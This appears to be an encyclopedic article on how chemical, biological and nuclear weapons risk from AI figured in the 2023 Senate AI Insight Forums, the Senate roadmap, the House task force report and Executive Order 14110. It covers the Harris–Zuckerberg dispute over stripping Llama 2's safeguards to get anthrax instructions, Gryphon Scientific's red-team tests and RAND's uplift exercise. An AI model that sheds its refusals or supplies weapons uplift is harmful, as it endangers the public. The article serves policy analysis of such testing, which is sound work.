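# Chemical, biological and nuclear weapons risk in the Senate AI Insight Forums, the 2024 Senate AI roadmap and the House AI task force report

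## The forums, the two reports and the fear of AI-assisted weapons

The AI Insight Forums were nine closed-door meetings on artificial intelligence that four United States senators held between 13 September and 6 December 2023. Chuck Schumer, a New York Democrat and then the Senate majority leader, ran them with Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. The four drew on the forums to write a 31-page policy document, the Senate roadmap, which they published on 15 May 2024. A bipartisan task force in the House of Representatives published a separate report on 17 December 2024.

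The fear that AI systems would help people make weapons of mass killing came up throughout this work. Officials call these chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. They were a small part of a programme that also covered jobs, elections, privacy and copyright, and the invited experts disagreed about how serious the danger was.

### Nine sessions behind closed doors

When Schumer announced the series in June 2023, "guarding against doomsday scenarios" was already on his list of topics, as Nextgov reported in *Schumer says 'don't count Congress out' when it comes to regulating AI* (2023). He thought ordinary committee hearings, in which senators take turns to question witnesses, would not work for a subject this complex. He wanted the experts to talk to one another "while senators and our staffs and others just listen," he said at an event that VentureBeat covered. The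 four hosts acted as moderators and invited all their Senate colleagues. In the roadmap the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, as the four called themselves, gave the aim as an "unvarnished discussion" among people who too seldom hear each other. An appendix to the roadmap lists who came:

| Date (2023) | Session | Names listed |
|---|---|---|
| 13 September | Inaugural forum | 31 |
| 24 October | Supporting US innovation in AI | 21 |
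| 1 November | AI and the workforce | 15 |
| 1 November | High impact uses of AI | 16 |
| 8 November | Elections and democracy | 18 |
| 8 November | Privacy and liability | 16 |
| 29 November | Transparency, explainability, intellectual property and copyright | 19 |
| 6 December | Safeguarding against AI risks | 17 |
| 6 December | National security | 21 |

That makes 174 names, though the senators wrote of "more than 150 experts" and Lazzaro (2023), in *2023's most pleasant surprise*, counted 165 guests. The difference of nine comes from the inaugural forum, where journalists counted 22 guests but the appendix lists 31 names, including two people each from Meta and Palantir. A few guests came to more than one session, so all of these figures include some people more than once.

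The December session on risk matters most for the weapons question. Its original title was "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios", which the senators softened to "Safeguarding Against AI Risks" in the roadmap. It was much smaller than the inaugural forum, which lasted most of a day and drew more than 65 senators, according to Miller (2023), in *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker*, the fullest outside account of the series. The risk session had seventeen participants and ran for two hours, one on dangers and one on remedies. Divided equally, that time would have given each participant about seven minutes to cover subjects ranging from deepfakes to nuclear war. Apart from the hosts, Miller names two senators who attended at least part of the session, Tammy Baldwin and Alex Padilla.

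The closed doors drew complaints from the start. Michigan Public's *The who's who of the tech world meet with senators to debate* (2023) reported that Senator Elizabeth Warren objected both to the exclusion of the press and to the fact that senators were "to sit there and ask no questions". Mike Capps, a software executive who spoke at the November session on transparency, told Lazzaro that nobody was playing to the cameras, that the senators' questions were well informed, and that around 80 congressional staff were taking notes. Privacy may well have improved the conversation, but it also left outsiders unable to check what a participant claimed about a weapon or a model. The doors were not closed to protect weapons secrets, since the senators had held a separate classified briefing on AI earlier in the year and forum guests talked freely to reporters afterwards.

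### From the forums to two advisory documents

Schumer expected legislation to follow the forums. In his prepared opening remarks in September (*Majority Leader Schumer Opening Remarks For The Senate's Inaugural AI Insight Forum*), he told his guests that legislators would listen and learn, and then "rely on our committees to lead the way." At the end of the last session he still spoke of drafting comprehensive legislation, but by May 2024 he had dropped that idea. *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap* (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, 2024) quotes him as unwilling to wait for "one huge comprehensive plan". Instead, different committees would turn parts of the roadmap into bills.

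Neither the roadmap nor the House report has legal force. Each gives the views of the members who signed it, as advice to their colleagues. A recommendation becomes law only if both chambers pass a bill containing it and the president signs the bill or Congress overrides a veto. In the roadmap, the four senators mostly "encourage" the "relevant committees" to "consider" something, and a committee could ignore them without breaking any rule. Fortune (2024) reported on the day the roadmap came out that legislation would be tough to pass.

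### What survives of the discussion

Unlike an ordinary hearing, none of the forums has a public transcript. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two computer scientists at the December risk session, had testified on AI under oath to a Senate subcommittee that July, and anyone can read their testimony and the senators' questions in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). Readers have to piece together what happened at the forums from four kinds of document.

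The written statements are the most substantial record of the forums. Senator Schumer's office, in *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, introduced them as "statements made at the forum". This is misleading, because the hosts had asked for statements of up to five pages before the event, according to Bourgon (2023), in *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*. Malo Bourgon runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of losing control of advanced AI. The statements are good evidence of what participants believed, but poor evidence of what they said in the room or how others answered. Bourgon, for example, recalled making a somewhat different point aloud from the one he argued in his statement. Coverage is also uneven, since the roadmap's appendix links to statements from 16 of the 17 participants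 in the December risk session and all 21 at the national security session, but to none from the inaugural forum.

Schumer's office also released his opening remarks, as prepared rather than as delivered. The roadmap summarizes each session in one paragraph, without names. For the December risk session, the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group wrote that participants "varied substantially in their level of concern" about catastrophe and agreed on the need for more research, including "standard baselines for risk assessment". That paragraph does not mention any particular weapon.

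The remaining source is press coverage. Miller lists "nuclear and bioweapons" among ten topics of the December risk session but does not record who argued what. Her report also shows how much the record depends on individual memory. Schumer opened the session by asking every participant for a probability of doom from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people in all areas. Russell told Miller that those who answered zero were almost exactly those with money at stake. He was not a neutral witness, since he had called for a pause in AI development, and there is no published list of answers to check his claim against. The same caution applies to the inaugural forum, where a dispute about anthrax instructions became public only through news reports and attendees' recollections.

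### The terms of the argument

Much of the disagreement is about *uplift*, which is how much an AI system raises a person's chance of doing harm compared with the tools they already have. The *baseline* is what the person could do without the system. A chatbot that repeats a recipe from a library book gives little uplift, even if its answer looks alarming. The baseline also depends on who is asking, since a trained microbiologist can already do much more than a beginner with a search engine.

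Developers *red-team* a system by trying to get harmful behaviour out of it. This can show that a model will give a dangerous answer. To learn whether the answer helps anyone, developers also need to compare people who use the model with people who work without it.

A *large language model*, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is trained on text and can answer questions and write. A *biological design tool*, such as AlphaFold, is trained on biological data and predicts or designs molecules. People usually worry that a language model might help an unskilled person do work that now takes an expert. They more often worry that a design tool might help a skilled person make something new and more harmful.

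Anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters, or weights, of an *open-weight model*. Its developer cannot take it back once copies have spread, and users can remove its safeguards. Bengio told the Senate Judiciary Committee in July 2023 that training a large model might cost a hundred million dollars, but adapting a published one to a new task was very cheap. His example was online trolling, but the costs would be the same for a more dangerous purpose.

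### Why weapons were on the agenda in 2023

ChatGPT had been public for less than ten months when the forums began. In March 2023 an open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Bengio and Russell were among its leading signatories, and nearly 34,000 people had signed by December. In July Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned the Senate Judiciary Committee's technology panel of a substantial risk, based on a straightforward extrapolation, that AI systems would within two to three years supply all the missing knowledge for large-scale biological attacks. Anthropic then sent one co-founder, Jack Clark, to the inaugural forum and another, Jared Kaplan, to the December session on risk.

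The White House secured voluntary safety commitments from seven AI companies in July and from eight more on 12 September, the day before the first forum. The commitments included thorough testing before release, but nobody could enforce them, as Senator Richard Blumenthal complained at the July hearing. By December Senator Schumer was raising the biological scenario himself, asking in prepared remarks published by his office whether AI could make it easier to create a "deadly novel pathogen".

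Just before the December sessions, Axios reported that many of its sources believed doomsday talk distracted from nearer harms or helped large companies by frightening lawmakers into rules that smaller rivals could not meet. Hodan Omaar, a policy analyst who took part in the risk session, told Axios that lawmakers should stay clear-eyed and not let "dogmatic narratives" crowd out good-faith work on potential risks, a position that leaves room for concern about weapons if the evidence supports it.

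### The executive order of October 2023

On 30 October 2023, between the second forum and the third, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, printed in the *Federal Register* (2023). An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies, based on powers the president already has from the Constitution or Congress, and a later president can withdraw it. Harris and Jaikaran (2024), in *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*, counted more than 100 specific actions for over 50 federal entities in Biden's order. The order seems to have had little effect on the Senate's conversation at first. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist who attended a forum two days later, told Miller that it did not influence the discussion at all.

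Biden's main tool was a reporting requirement. He used the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents certain powers over industry for national defence, to have the Secretary of Commerce require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models". These were broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well at tasks posing a serious security risk. The leading example was a model "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to design, make, acquire or use CBRN weapons. This was in effect an uplift test with non-experts as the baseline. A model that could help build a weapon met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards, such as training it to refuse.

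Companies had to report their training plans, how they protected their model weights, and their red-teaming results. Until the government issued testing guidance, these had to include the results of any tests of whether the model made it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons. The reporting section did not let the government stop a model's release.

Since nobody could say in advance how much a model would lower the barrier, Biden set an interim threshold that companies could calculate. The duty applied to any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, or more than 10<sup>23</sup> if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data. Biological design tools need far less computing power than the largest chatbots, so a single threshold would probably have missed them. Computing power is only a stand-in for danger, so the thresholds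 could miss harmful models and cover harmless ones.

Several provisions were meant to produce better evidence. The Secretary of Homeland Security had 180 days, or until late April 2024, to evaluate how people might misuse AI to develop or produce CBRN weapons, and how AI might help counter them. The secretary also had to report to the president on which types of model might pose such risks and recommend how to oversee their training, release and use. The Secretary of Defense was to commission a study from the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine on AI and biosecurity, including models trained on biological data. The Department of Energy had 270 days to draw up and start carrying out a plan for tools to test whether models produce nuclear, chemical or biological threats. For open-weight models, Biden asked only for a public consultation and a report, which suggests that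 the government had not yet settled how to handle them.

The order also addressed the genetic material that someone who designs a pathogen on a computer still has to obtain. Commercial suppliers make custom DNA and RNA, and *synthesis screening* means that they check what customers order and who the customers are. Biden gave the White House science office 180 days to write a screening framework, with criteria for dangerous sequences and methods for vetting buyers. The order only encouraged suppliers to follow the framework, but within a further 180 days, agencies that fund life-science research were to require the researchers they funded to buy from suppliers who complied. This requirement did not cover buyers without federal grants, who presumably pose the greater risk.

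The order lasted less than fifteen months. President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, in *Executive Order 14148* (2025), along with 77 other actions of the previous administration. Revocation did not automatically cancel what agencies had already done. A further order, printed in the Federal Register (2025) at the end of that month, told White House advisers and agency heads to review all actions taken under Biden's order. If an action hindered the new policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind it as the law allowed, and to grant whatever exemptions they could in the meantime. The four senators had written their roadmap while Biden's order was in force, and the House task force reported five weeks before the revocation.

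## The first forum's dispute over anthrax instructions, and weapons at the other forums

At the first forum, nearly seven weeks before Biden signed his executive order, two guests argued over whether Llama 2, a free large language model whose weights Meta had published that July, could help someone make a biological weapon. Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology and a prominent campaigner for regulating social media, told the senators that it could. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, answered that anyone could already find the information online. The underlying policy question was whether companies should release open-weight models at all, and neither man seems to have offered evidence that could have settled it.

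### How the exchange became public

The Washington Post reported the exchange on the day of the meeting, in a story that the Press Herald reprinted. Harris told the room that his team had needed $800 and a few hours to remove Meta's safety controls from Llama 2, and that the model then gave instructions for a biological weapon when prompted. Zuckerberg retorted that anyone could find them on the internet. The reporters cited two unnamed sources familiar with the meeting and did not say which weapon Harris meant.

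The anthrax detail came out the following week, when Kali Hays and Bryan Metzger of Business Insider reported that Harris had described a detailed walkthrough for making anthrax as a weapon. Their sources were two senators who had been present and a third person familiar with the forum. In their account, Zuckerberg said that anyone looking for such a guide could find one on YouTube. Harris answered that no such guides came up there, and that even if they did, only a powerful AI model could give the level of detail that Llama 2 had given.

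The Associated Press story by Jalonick and O'Brien (2023), *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Bill Gates huddle for hours behind closed*, relied on a single unnamed attendee, who recalled Zuckerberg raising the choice between closed and open models. The story doesn't mention weapons, but that probably means little, since it is timestamped 1.06 pm, when the six-hour meeting was probably still going on.

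The Post and Business Insider both report that Harris said he had got weapon instructions out of Llama 2, and that Zuckerberg disputed how much they mattered, not whether they existed. But "on YouTube" is a much narrower claim than "on the internet", and a few minutes of searching could have tested it. The two accounts also describe the test differently. In the Post's version, the engineers altered the model, which only someone with the weights can do. Business Insider reports that they took Llama 2 for a "test drive" and got the walkthrough "after some prompting", which users of a closed chatbot can also try. Both versions could be true, because engineers would remove the safeguards before asking their questions, but only the Post's describes a danger specific to open-weight models.

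Meta declined to comment to either outlet. Harris told the Post in a statement that Meta had "unilaterally decided for the whole world what was 'safe'", and did not respond to Business Insider. Neither report mentions a transcript of the model's answer or a biologist who had checked it. The public evidence for the anthrax claim is therefore a few unnamed people's recollections of how Harris described a test.

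One of the senators told Business Insider that the exchange caught people's attention because 24 of the 26 panellists otherwise kept saying the same thing. But the discussion went straight on to the next speaker, the senator said, and all three of Business Insider's sources agreed that nobody examined the claim at length. The format gave participants little chance to do so. Each guest had three minutes to speak on a topic of their choice, Jalonick and O'Brien reported, and individual senators could not ask questions during the morning.

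### What Harris would have had to show

Harris made two claims that need different evidence: that a small team could cheaply remove Llama 2's safeguards, and that the text the model then produced would help someone make a weapon.

The claim about safeguards is easy to believe. A developer first trains a language model on a vast body of text and only afterwards trains it to refuse dangerous requests. The later training doesn't reliably erase what the model has learned, so anyone who holds the weights can train the refusals away. Eric Schmidt wrote in *The AI-Enabled Future of U.S. National Security*, his statement for the ninth forum, that guardrails in general "appear to be easy to remove by a sophisticated attacker". Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was an investor in many AI companies and had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem. A person familiar with Meta told Business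 Insider that any large language model above a certain size would produce anthrax instructions unless its developer deliberately restricted it.

To support his claim about weapons, Harris first had to show that the instructions were accurate. Language models in 2023 often invented facts, and the errors were hard to spot because the writing was just as fluent when it was wrong. The senators could not have told a sound protocol from a plausible but wrong one, and software engineers presumably could not have either. Checking the instructions takes specialists with laboratory experience, who should ideally grade them without knowing whether a model or a person wrote them.

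The instructions had to be complete as well as accurate. Making a weapon involves several stages, some of which depend on practical skill learned in a lab. Instructions that cover the easy stages but skip a hard one leave a beginner stuck. They may even do some good if a would-be attacker wastes months on them.

Finally, Harris needed a comparison, and the obvious one was to give one group of people the altered model and another group only a search engine, set both the same task and time limit, and have experts score the results. A third group, using Llama 2 with its safeguards intact, would have shown how much the $800 alteration changed the results. Harris is not reported to have done any of this by September. The senators first received measured comparisons with internet search in December, in evidence from the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific.

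There were also reasons to doubt the claim on its face. In July, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, had warned that AI might be able to guide someone through an attack in two to three years, which implies that the best models of 2023 could not yet do so. If he was right, Llama 2 probably could not either, since Schmidt placed it with the cheaper "mid-tier" models, which he put eighteen months to two years behind the leaders. Added together, however, the two estimates would put the ability into freely available models some time between early 2027 and the middle of 2028.

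Harris also needed the instructions to be both accurate and hard to find elsewhere, which were difficult to reconcile. Llama 2 had learned from text, much of it from the internet, so if its instructions were correct, the facts in them were probably already public. The model had probably made up any details that were not public. Harris could have resolved this tension by arguing that Llama 2 had gathered true but scattered facts and put them in a usable order. That is a reasonable hypothesis, and the comparison with a search engine would have tested it.

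### The argument that it is already on the internet

Zuckerberg's reply made a fair argument about the baseline. If a beginner with a search engine could do as well as a beginner with Llama 2, the model added no danger, and withdrawing it would have protected nobody. But he needed to measure the baseline, and he only asserted it. He also treated information as either available or not, when the effort of finding and using it greatly affects who succeeds.

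Even when the facts are all public, they may be scattered across papers, manuals and forums of very uneven quality. Someone has to find them, judge which to trust and work out the order. Trained scientists do this routinely, but people without training often fail or give up. A model that correctly assembles the facts in one answer saves them that work. Even a modest saving could matter if an attacker is not especially diligent or clever.

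Zuckerberg's comparison with a video also overlooks troubleshooting. Unlike a video, a language model takes follow-up questions, so a user can describe a failed attempt and ask what went wrong. Llama 2's answers may well have been poor, in which case Zuckerberg was right about that model. But his argument weakens as models improve, so senators could not safely have used it as a rule for later releases.

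Moreover, Meta could not recall Llama 2, whereas YouTube can delete a video and a search engine can stop listing a page. In *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark to the AI Insight Forum*, written for the second forum in October, Max Tegmark (2023) called publishing a model's weights "an irreversible act" that makes it virtually impossible to control the model or anything derived from it. Tegmark is a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and heads the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the March 2023 letter calling for a pause.

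Zuckerberg had come to the first forum with a prepared case for open models. *Mark Zuckerberg's Remarks at AI Forum* (Zuckerberg, 2023) did not mention weapons, but it did list Meta's safeguards. The company selected its training data, had people inside and outside the company red-team the models, fine-tuned them to behave well, and worked with cloud providers that added filters to the versions "most people will actually use". But someone who wants a weapon can run a downloaded copy on a private machine, without the cloud filters, and can pay to undo the fine-tuning. Red-teaming finds faults but does not repair copies already in circulation. Of the measures on Zuckerberg's list, only the choice of training data stays with the model, because a model cannot reveal what it never learned, though a person with the right documents could still train it on the missing material.

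Zuckerberg's better argument was about other suppliers. He said the next leading open model came from Abu Dhabi, and he thought it better for American companies, which could work with the government, to set the standard. The comparison is then with rival models rather than with the internet. If an equally capable foreign model is free to download, holding back an American one achieves little. But every developer can reason this way, and if they all do, the most capable models will spread however dangerous they are.

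Zuckerberg also said that Meta did not publish everything it made and would reconsider if systems came close to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. That would be very late to stop for weapons risk, since a model could become a competent laboratory adviser long before then. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took a position between the two men when he spoke to reporters that day. According to the Press Herald, he thought that open release was fine for some systems and perhaps unwise for some future ones, and that "we need to evaluate the models as they go". The House task force returned to open models in its December 2024 report.

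### Weapons at the other forums

The only other forum reported to have had a comparable dispute was the one on risk, held on 6 December. Miller's lists of the issues discussed at eight of the nine forums have sixty entries in all, and only one mentions weapons of mass destruction.

| Forum | Issues listed | Entry closest to these weapons |
|---|---|---|
| First: inaugural | 5 | National security |
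| Second: innovation | 6 | Open models and national security |
| Third: workforce | no list | |
| Fourth: high impact uses | 10 | Critical infrastructure |
| Fifth: elections | 4 | Mandatory risk assessments |
| Sixth: privacy and liability | 7 | Open and proprietary models |
| Seventh: transparency and copyright | 10 | Open models |
| Eighth: risk | 10 | Nuclear and bioweapons |
| Ninth: national security | 8 | Military uses of AI |

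These lists are a rough guide. The one for the first forum omits the anthrax exchange, so the others could also omit a passing remark about weapons. They do show where the senators and their guests spent their time. The workforce session was mostly about trade unions, the elections session about deepfakes, and the copyright session about royalties.

Open models came up repeatedly, mostly without mention of weapons. Mark Surman of the Mozilla Foundation, a non-profit that promotes open software, told Miller he was surprised that other guests at the sixth forum, in November, did not treat open models as a threat to national security. He accepted that AI would bring security risks in future but called linking them to open source a "red herring". Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, said that both open and proprietary models carried risks.

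Jain had a point, because closed systems also give out dangerous information. Business Insider noted that earlier in 2023 someone had got a recipe for napalm from a bot built on ChatGPT. But a company that runs its own model can correct such a fault for all its users at once and can close an offender's account. Surman argued that when many outsiders can examine a system, they find and fix its weaknesses. This works well for ordinary software because careful users install the repaired version, but an attacker would keep using the old one.

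Tegmark had organized much of the public alarm about AI, but in his statement for the second forum he described no weapon, biological or otherwise. The US Senate's *Statements From The Second Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* lists 18 of the 21 guests and omits him, but his institute published the text. He warned of mass casualties and even extinction. He feared systems so capable that people could neither understand nor control them, which is a different problem from a person using an obedient system to do harm.

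Tegmark's remedies would nevertheless have covered misuse. He wanted independent audits and a licence before any highly capable general model went into use, with the developer required to prove the model safe. The auditors would have assessed the risk of publishing the weights, and the licence could have restricted or forbidden publication. Under this scheme, Meta would have had to answer Harris's claim before releasing Llama 2. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, had already spoken against licensing at the first forum, according to the attendee quoted by Jalonick and O'Brien.

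### Nuclear weapons and nuclear command

The word "nuclear" appears often in the record of the forums, but usually as a comparison, not in discussion of AI and nuclear weapons. Tegmark cited the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident to argue that weak regulation can ruin an industry, and quoted a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Guests at the first forum talked about an international agency for AI modelled on nuclear regulators.

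When people do mean nuclear weapons, they may be referring to either of two dangers. The first is misuse, in which AI helps a state or group build a bomb it could not otherwise build. The main obstacle is getting enriched uranium or plutonium, which no chatbot can provide, though a model might help with design, engineering or evading export controls. The second danger is in nuclear command, in countries that already have the bomb. Their armed forces might use AI to detect an incoming attack, advise a leader or pass on orders, and an error or a rushed decision could start a war. Testing commercial models for weapons knowledge helps against misuse but does almost nothing about command, where safety depends on military rules and agreements between governments.

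The ninth forum, on national security, was the natural place for both subjects. The US Senate's *Statements From The Ninth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 guests, including a former head of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory. But the hosts framed the session around military advantage. In *Senator Schumer Opening Remarks*, Schumer (2023) spoke of intelligence, cyber operations, drones and fighter jets, and described the risk as adversaries getting ahead. Miller counted eight references to China, its government or its investors in a speech of roughly 450 words.

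The former laboratory director, Charles McMillan (2023), wrote in his statement, *AI an Essential National Security Asset*, about maintaining the weapons the United States already has. He thought AI could find early signs of trouble in stockpile inspection data, catch faults in the manufacture of pits (the plutonium cores of warheads) and speed up the simulations scientists use to judge how weapons would perform. He did not discuss whether AI might help anyone else build a bomb, or what part it should play in a decision to launch one.

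Two of McMillan's remarks come close to those subjects. He said the laboratories' data and results would stay highly classified and separate from commercial training platforms. If that separation holds, a public chatbot would have less weapons knowledge to reveal, although it could still draw on material that has leaked or been declassified. He also asked whether AI could improve the theory of deterrence. Strategists of the 1950s and 1960s had reasoned from games with two players and nothing hidden, whereas several countries now have nuclear weapons and conceal their intentions. Since AI systems had learned to beat people at multiplayer poker, he wondered whether researchers could build similar games about international crises. That research might influence the advice leaders receive, but it would not give AI a role in command.

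McMillan presented AI only as a defence against chemical and biological threats. The national laboratories had worked with the Department of Homeland Security to assess such threats and had applied their computing to the Covid epidemic. He hoped AI would help predict how diseases spread.

Rob Portman, a former Republican senator from Ohio who co-founded the Senate's AI caucus, focused on other harms. Portman (2023), in *Written Statement of Senator Rob Portman*, named disinformation and deepfakes as the distinctive danger of generative AI, and worried about China taking American research. He opposed a single regulator modeled on the Food and Drug Administration, which Tegmark had cited as an example, and wanted anyone proposing new powers to explain first why existing ones fell short. But he left room for "structures to monitor and manage novel risks from the most advanced AI systems". He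 gave no examples of such risks, though help with a biological weapon could have qualified.

Tegmark at the second forum and McMillan, Portman and Schmidt at the ninth all wrote at length about powerful AI or national security, but none described a case of someone using AI to make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. These four are a small share of the 40 guests with published statements from those two sessions, and others may have described one. Still, the omission suggests that the subject was not yet a standard part of the national security case for acting on AI, even five weeks after Biden had made it central to his reporting rule.

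Schmidt called the spread of cheap, powerful models "a large-scale proliferation problem", borrowing the language of nuclear arms control, and expected models suitable for misuse to turn up at least on the dark web. He wanted the government to set thresholds in advance, so that if a model "can do X, then we should stop and consider" how to handle the new ability, but he did not say what X should be. He also thought some dangers were serious enough that the tests for them should be secret. Secret tests would make a dispute like the one between Harris and Zuckerberg in September harder to settle, because outsiders could not check the results.

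## The Gryphon Scientific evidence given to the December 2023 session

At the risk session on 6 December 2023, Rocco Casagrande of Gryphon Scientific gave the forums' most detailed evidence on weapons. Casagrande (2023), in *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific*, told the senators that the leading models contained a surprising amount of knowledge about biological weapons but still made too many mistakes to be of much use to an attacker. He said those mistakes might be largely gone within a year.

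### What Gryphon asked the models

Anthropic had approached Gryphon first, and by December the consultancy had spent ten months working with several developers. Its staff, who had advanced degrees in virology or microbiology, wrote a rubric of several dozen questions about the gaps in knowledge that might stop someone from making a biological weapon. The questions covered the whole process, from choosing and obtaining an agent to producing, preparing and using it.

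Casagrande reported that the models could give useful, accurate and detailed information at every stage. Experienced scientists could get help with the later stages, which their training does not cover, while people with less training could get help choosing an approach and working out why a laboratory procedure had failed. A team member who had done postdoctoral research on a virus capable of causing a pandemic judged that the models could solve common problems with that virus about as well as a postdoctoral researcher.

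The statement contains no sample questions, scores or model names. Some of that secrecy was unavoidable, because graded answers would be useful to an attacker. But it meant that senators had to trust a firm whose clients made the products it was testing. It is hard to say which way the firm's interests would bias the results. Gryphon presumably did not want to embarrass its clients, but a biosecurity consultancy also gets more work when people take biological risk seriously.

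Gryphon also ran a series of workshops for Anthropic, in which more than 20 biosecurity experts discussed which kinds of misuse developers should prevent and which gaps in knowledge currently hindered that misuse. Beyond weapons, they considered damage to ecosystems and to the biotechnology industry, and the reconstruction of details that scientists had removed from sensitive papers. Anthropic could use the resulting list to decide what to train its models to refuse. The list records the experts' opinions about what would be dangerous and contains no evidence of what any model could do.

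### Answers that are right some of the time

A language model writes by calculating a probability for each possible next word, or piece of a word, and then choosing partly at random. It may therefore answer the same question correctly once and incorrectly the next time. Because a single answer could easily be unusually good or bad, Gryphon put each question to the models at least ten times. Casagrande reported that the models answered almost all the questions accurately at least sometimes, and some critical ones accurately nearly every time.

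"At least sometimes" could describe quite a poor model. A model that gets a question right only one time in ten still has a 65 per cent chance of producing at least one correct answer in ten attempts. An expert could read all ten answers and pick out a correct one, but a beginner would have no good way to choose between them because they would all be fluent. In slides on the California State Assembly's website, Gryphon Scientific similarly concluded that current models could give most malicious actors only limited help, partly because few users were competent enough to correct the errors.

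Beginners have some ways around this. They can ask repeatedly and take the most common answer, but that fails when the model usually makes the same mistake. They can check each answer against published papers, but then they have to do the work the model was supposed to save. Or they can try the procedure and see whether it works, which takes time and materials.

Errors also accumulate over a long project. Suppose a task has ten steps, the model's advice on each is right 80 per cent of the time, and the user can't spot or repair mistakes. The chance of getting through all ten steps is then about 11 per cent. It rises to about 60 per cent if the advice is 95 per cent accurate, and to about 90 per cent if it is 99 per cent accurate. Real steps are not independent like this and people recover from some mistakes, so the figures are only illustrative. But they show how a model could impress an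 expert who questions it and still be a poor guide for a beginner, and why a fairly small gain in reliability could matter a great deal.

### The forecast about next year's models

To see how quickly the answers were improving, Gryphon worked with developers to simulate the performance of models from several months or a year earlier. It used more than a dozen questions, "asked 10,000 times". Casagrande did not make clear whether that was the number for each question or the total. The margin of error in estimating accuracy on each question would be about one percentage point if it was the number for each question and about four if it was the total, compared with as much as 30 for ten attempts.

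The earlier versions did significantly worse. Casagrande inferred that the next generation of models would make fewer errors and invent less, possibly as soon as 2024. He wrote that a year earlier Gryphon would probably have judged the risk low, because the models did not understand scientific concepts, and that a year later "models that could truly aid misuse might already be available".

The forecast depended on progress continuing at about the same pace, which was a reasonable assumption in December 2023, and on better answers to Gryphon's questions making people better at the work. The tests could not show the second, because the only people involved were the experts asking the questions. Casagrande also gave no error rates, so the senators could tell that the models were improving but not how much more they had to improve.

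### The RAND planning exercise

Casagrande acknowledged that an accurate answer does not show that a model is more useful than a search engine or a library. Alexander Titus, another participant in the session, also urged senators to ask how much AI adds to a baseline. Casagrande cited one such comparison, an exercise that RAND, a policy research organisation, ran with his team.

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) appeared in January, the month after the forum, with the full results. Twelve teams of three researchers played attackers and planned a biological attack on paper. Three teams worked on each of four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two each also had one of two language models, which the report calls A and B. The teams had seven weeks, and each person could work up to 80 hours.

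Eight experts then marked the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). Four biology specialists scored the science, and four security specialists scored how the attackers would carry out the attack. Mouton and colleagues multiplied the two marks and took the square root, so that a plan with good science but unworkable logistics would still score badly.

| Average score out of 9 | Internet only | With model A | With model B | Both models |
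|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological feasibility | 4.13 | 3.63 | 3.13 | 3.38 |
| Operational feasibility | 3.06 | 3.94 | 2.81 | 3.38 |
| Combined score | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 | 3.30 |

Casagrande told the senators that teams with a language model planned the operational side "significantly better", and that the scientific side showed no significant difference. The published figures support only the second claim. Operational plans scored 0.31 points higher on average with a model, but the p-value was 0.41. If the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 41 per cent of the time. Researchers usually call a result significant only when that figure is below 5 per cent. Even the larger gain with model A, 0.88 points, had a p-value of 0.14.

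Casagrande had called his result preliminary, and the marking process may explain the change. The experts marked the plans individually, then met for two days to discuss them and submit final scores. Mouton and colleagues report that this process lowered scores by more than half a point on average. That is more than the operational gap between the two groups, so a summary based on the early marks could well have looked different. Casagrande may also have been thinking mainly of model A, or have meant "significantly" in its everyday sense. The published analysis should replace his account, because he gave the senators a stronger claim about present danger than the data could support.

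The published result is weak evidence of safety, however. Mouton and colleagues estimated that they could have detected a difference of about one point on the scale, but would have needed a sample ten times larger to detect one as small as the 0.22-point drop in the combined score. With only four internet-only teams, one unusual team could shift the average, and one of them spent the first page of its plan disputing the premise of its scenario. Team make-up seems to have mattered more than access to a model. Of three extra teams outside the main comparison, two with little knowledge of biology or language models came last and third from last of all fifteen. The third, skilled at getting round safeguards but with no background in biology, came first, though only four experts marked its plan and it skipped the final discussion. Mouton and colleagues attributed its success to careful reading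 of scientific papers.

No plan reached the level the markers called satisfactory, and nobody attempted any laboratory work. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought RAND might have overstated its result when it concluded that language models do not increase the risk of an attack, since it had tested only planning. The exercise also did not resolve the September dispute over Llama 2. Harris said his team had tested a model with its safeguards removed, but RAND did not test any such model, and Model A refused many detailed questions.

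Gryphon helped design the exercise and supplied 18 of the 45 role-players and two of the eight markers, so the exercise was not an independent check on Gryphon's earlier work. Casagrande told the senators that a "major shortcoming" remained: nobody had yet run a comparison large enough to establish how much language models would help someone misuse biology, or in what way.

### The larger trials of 2025

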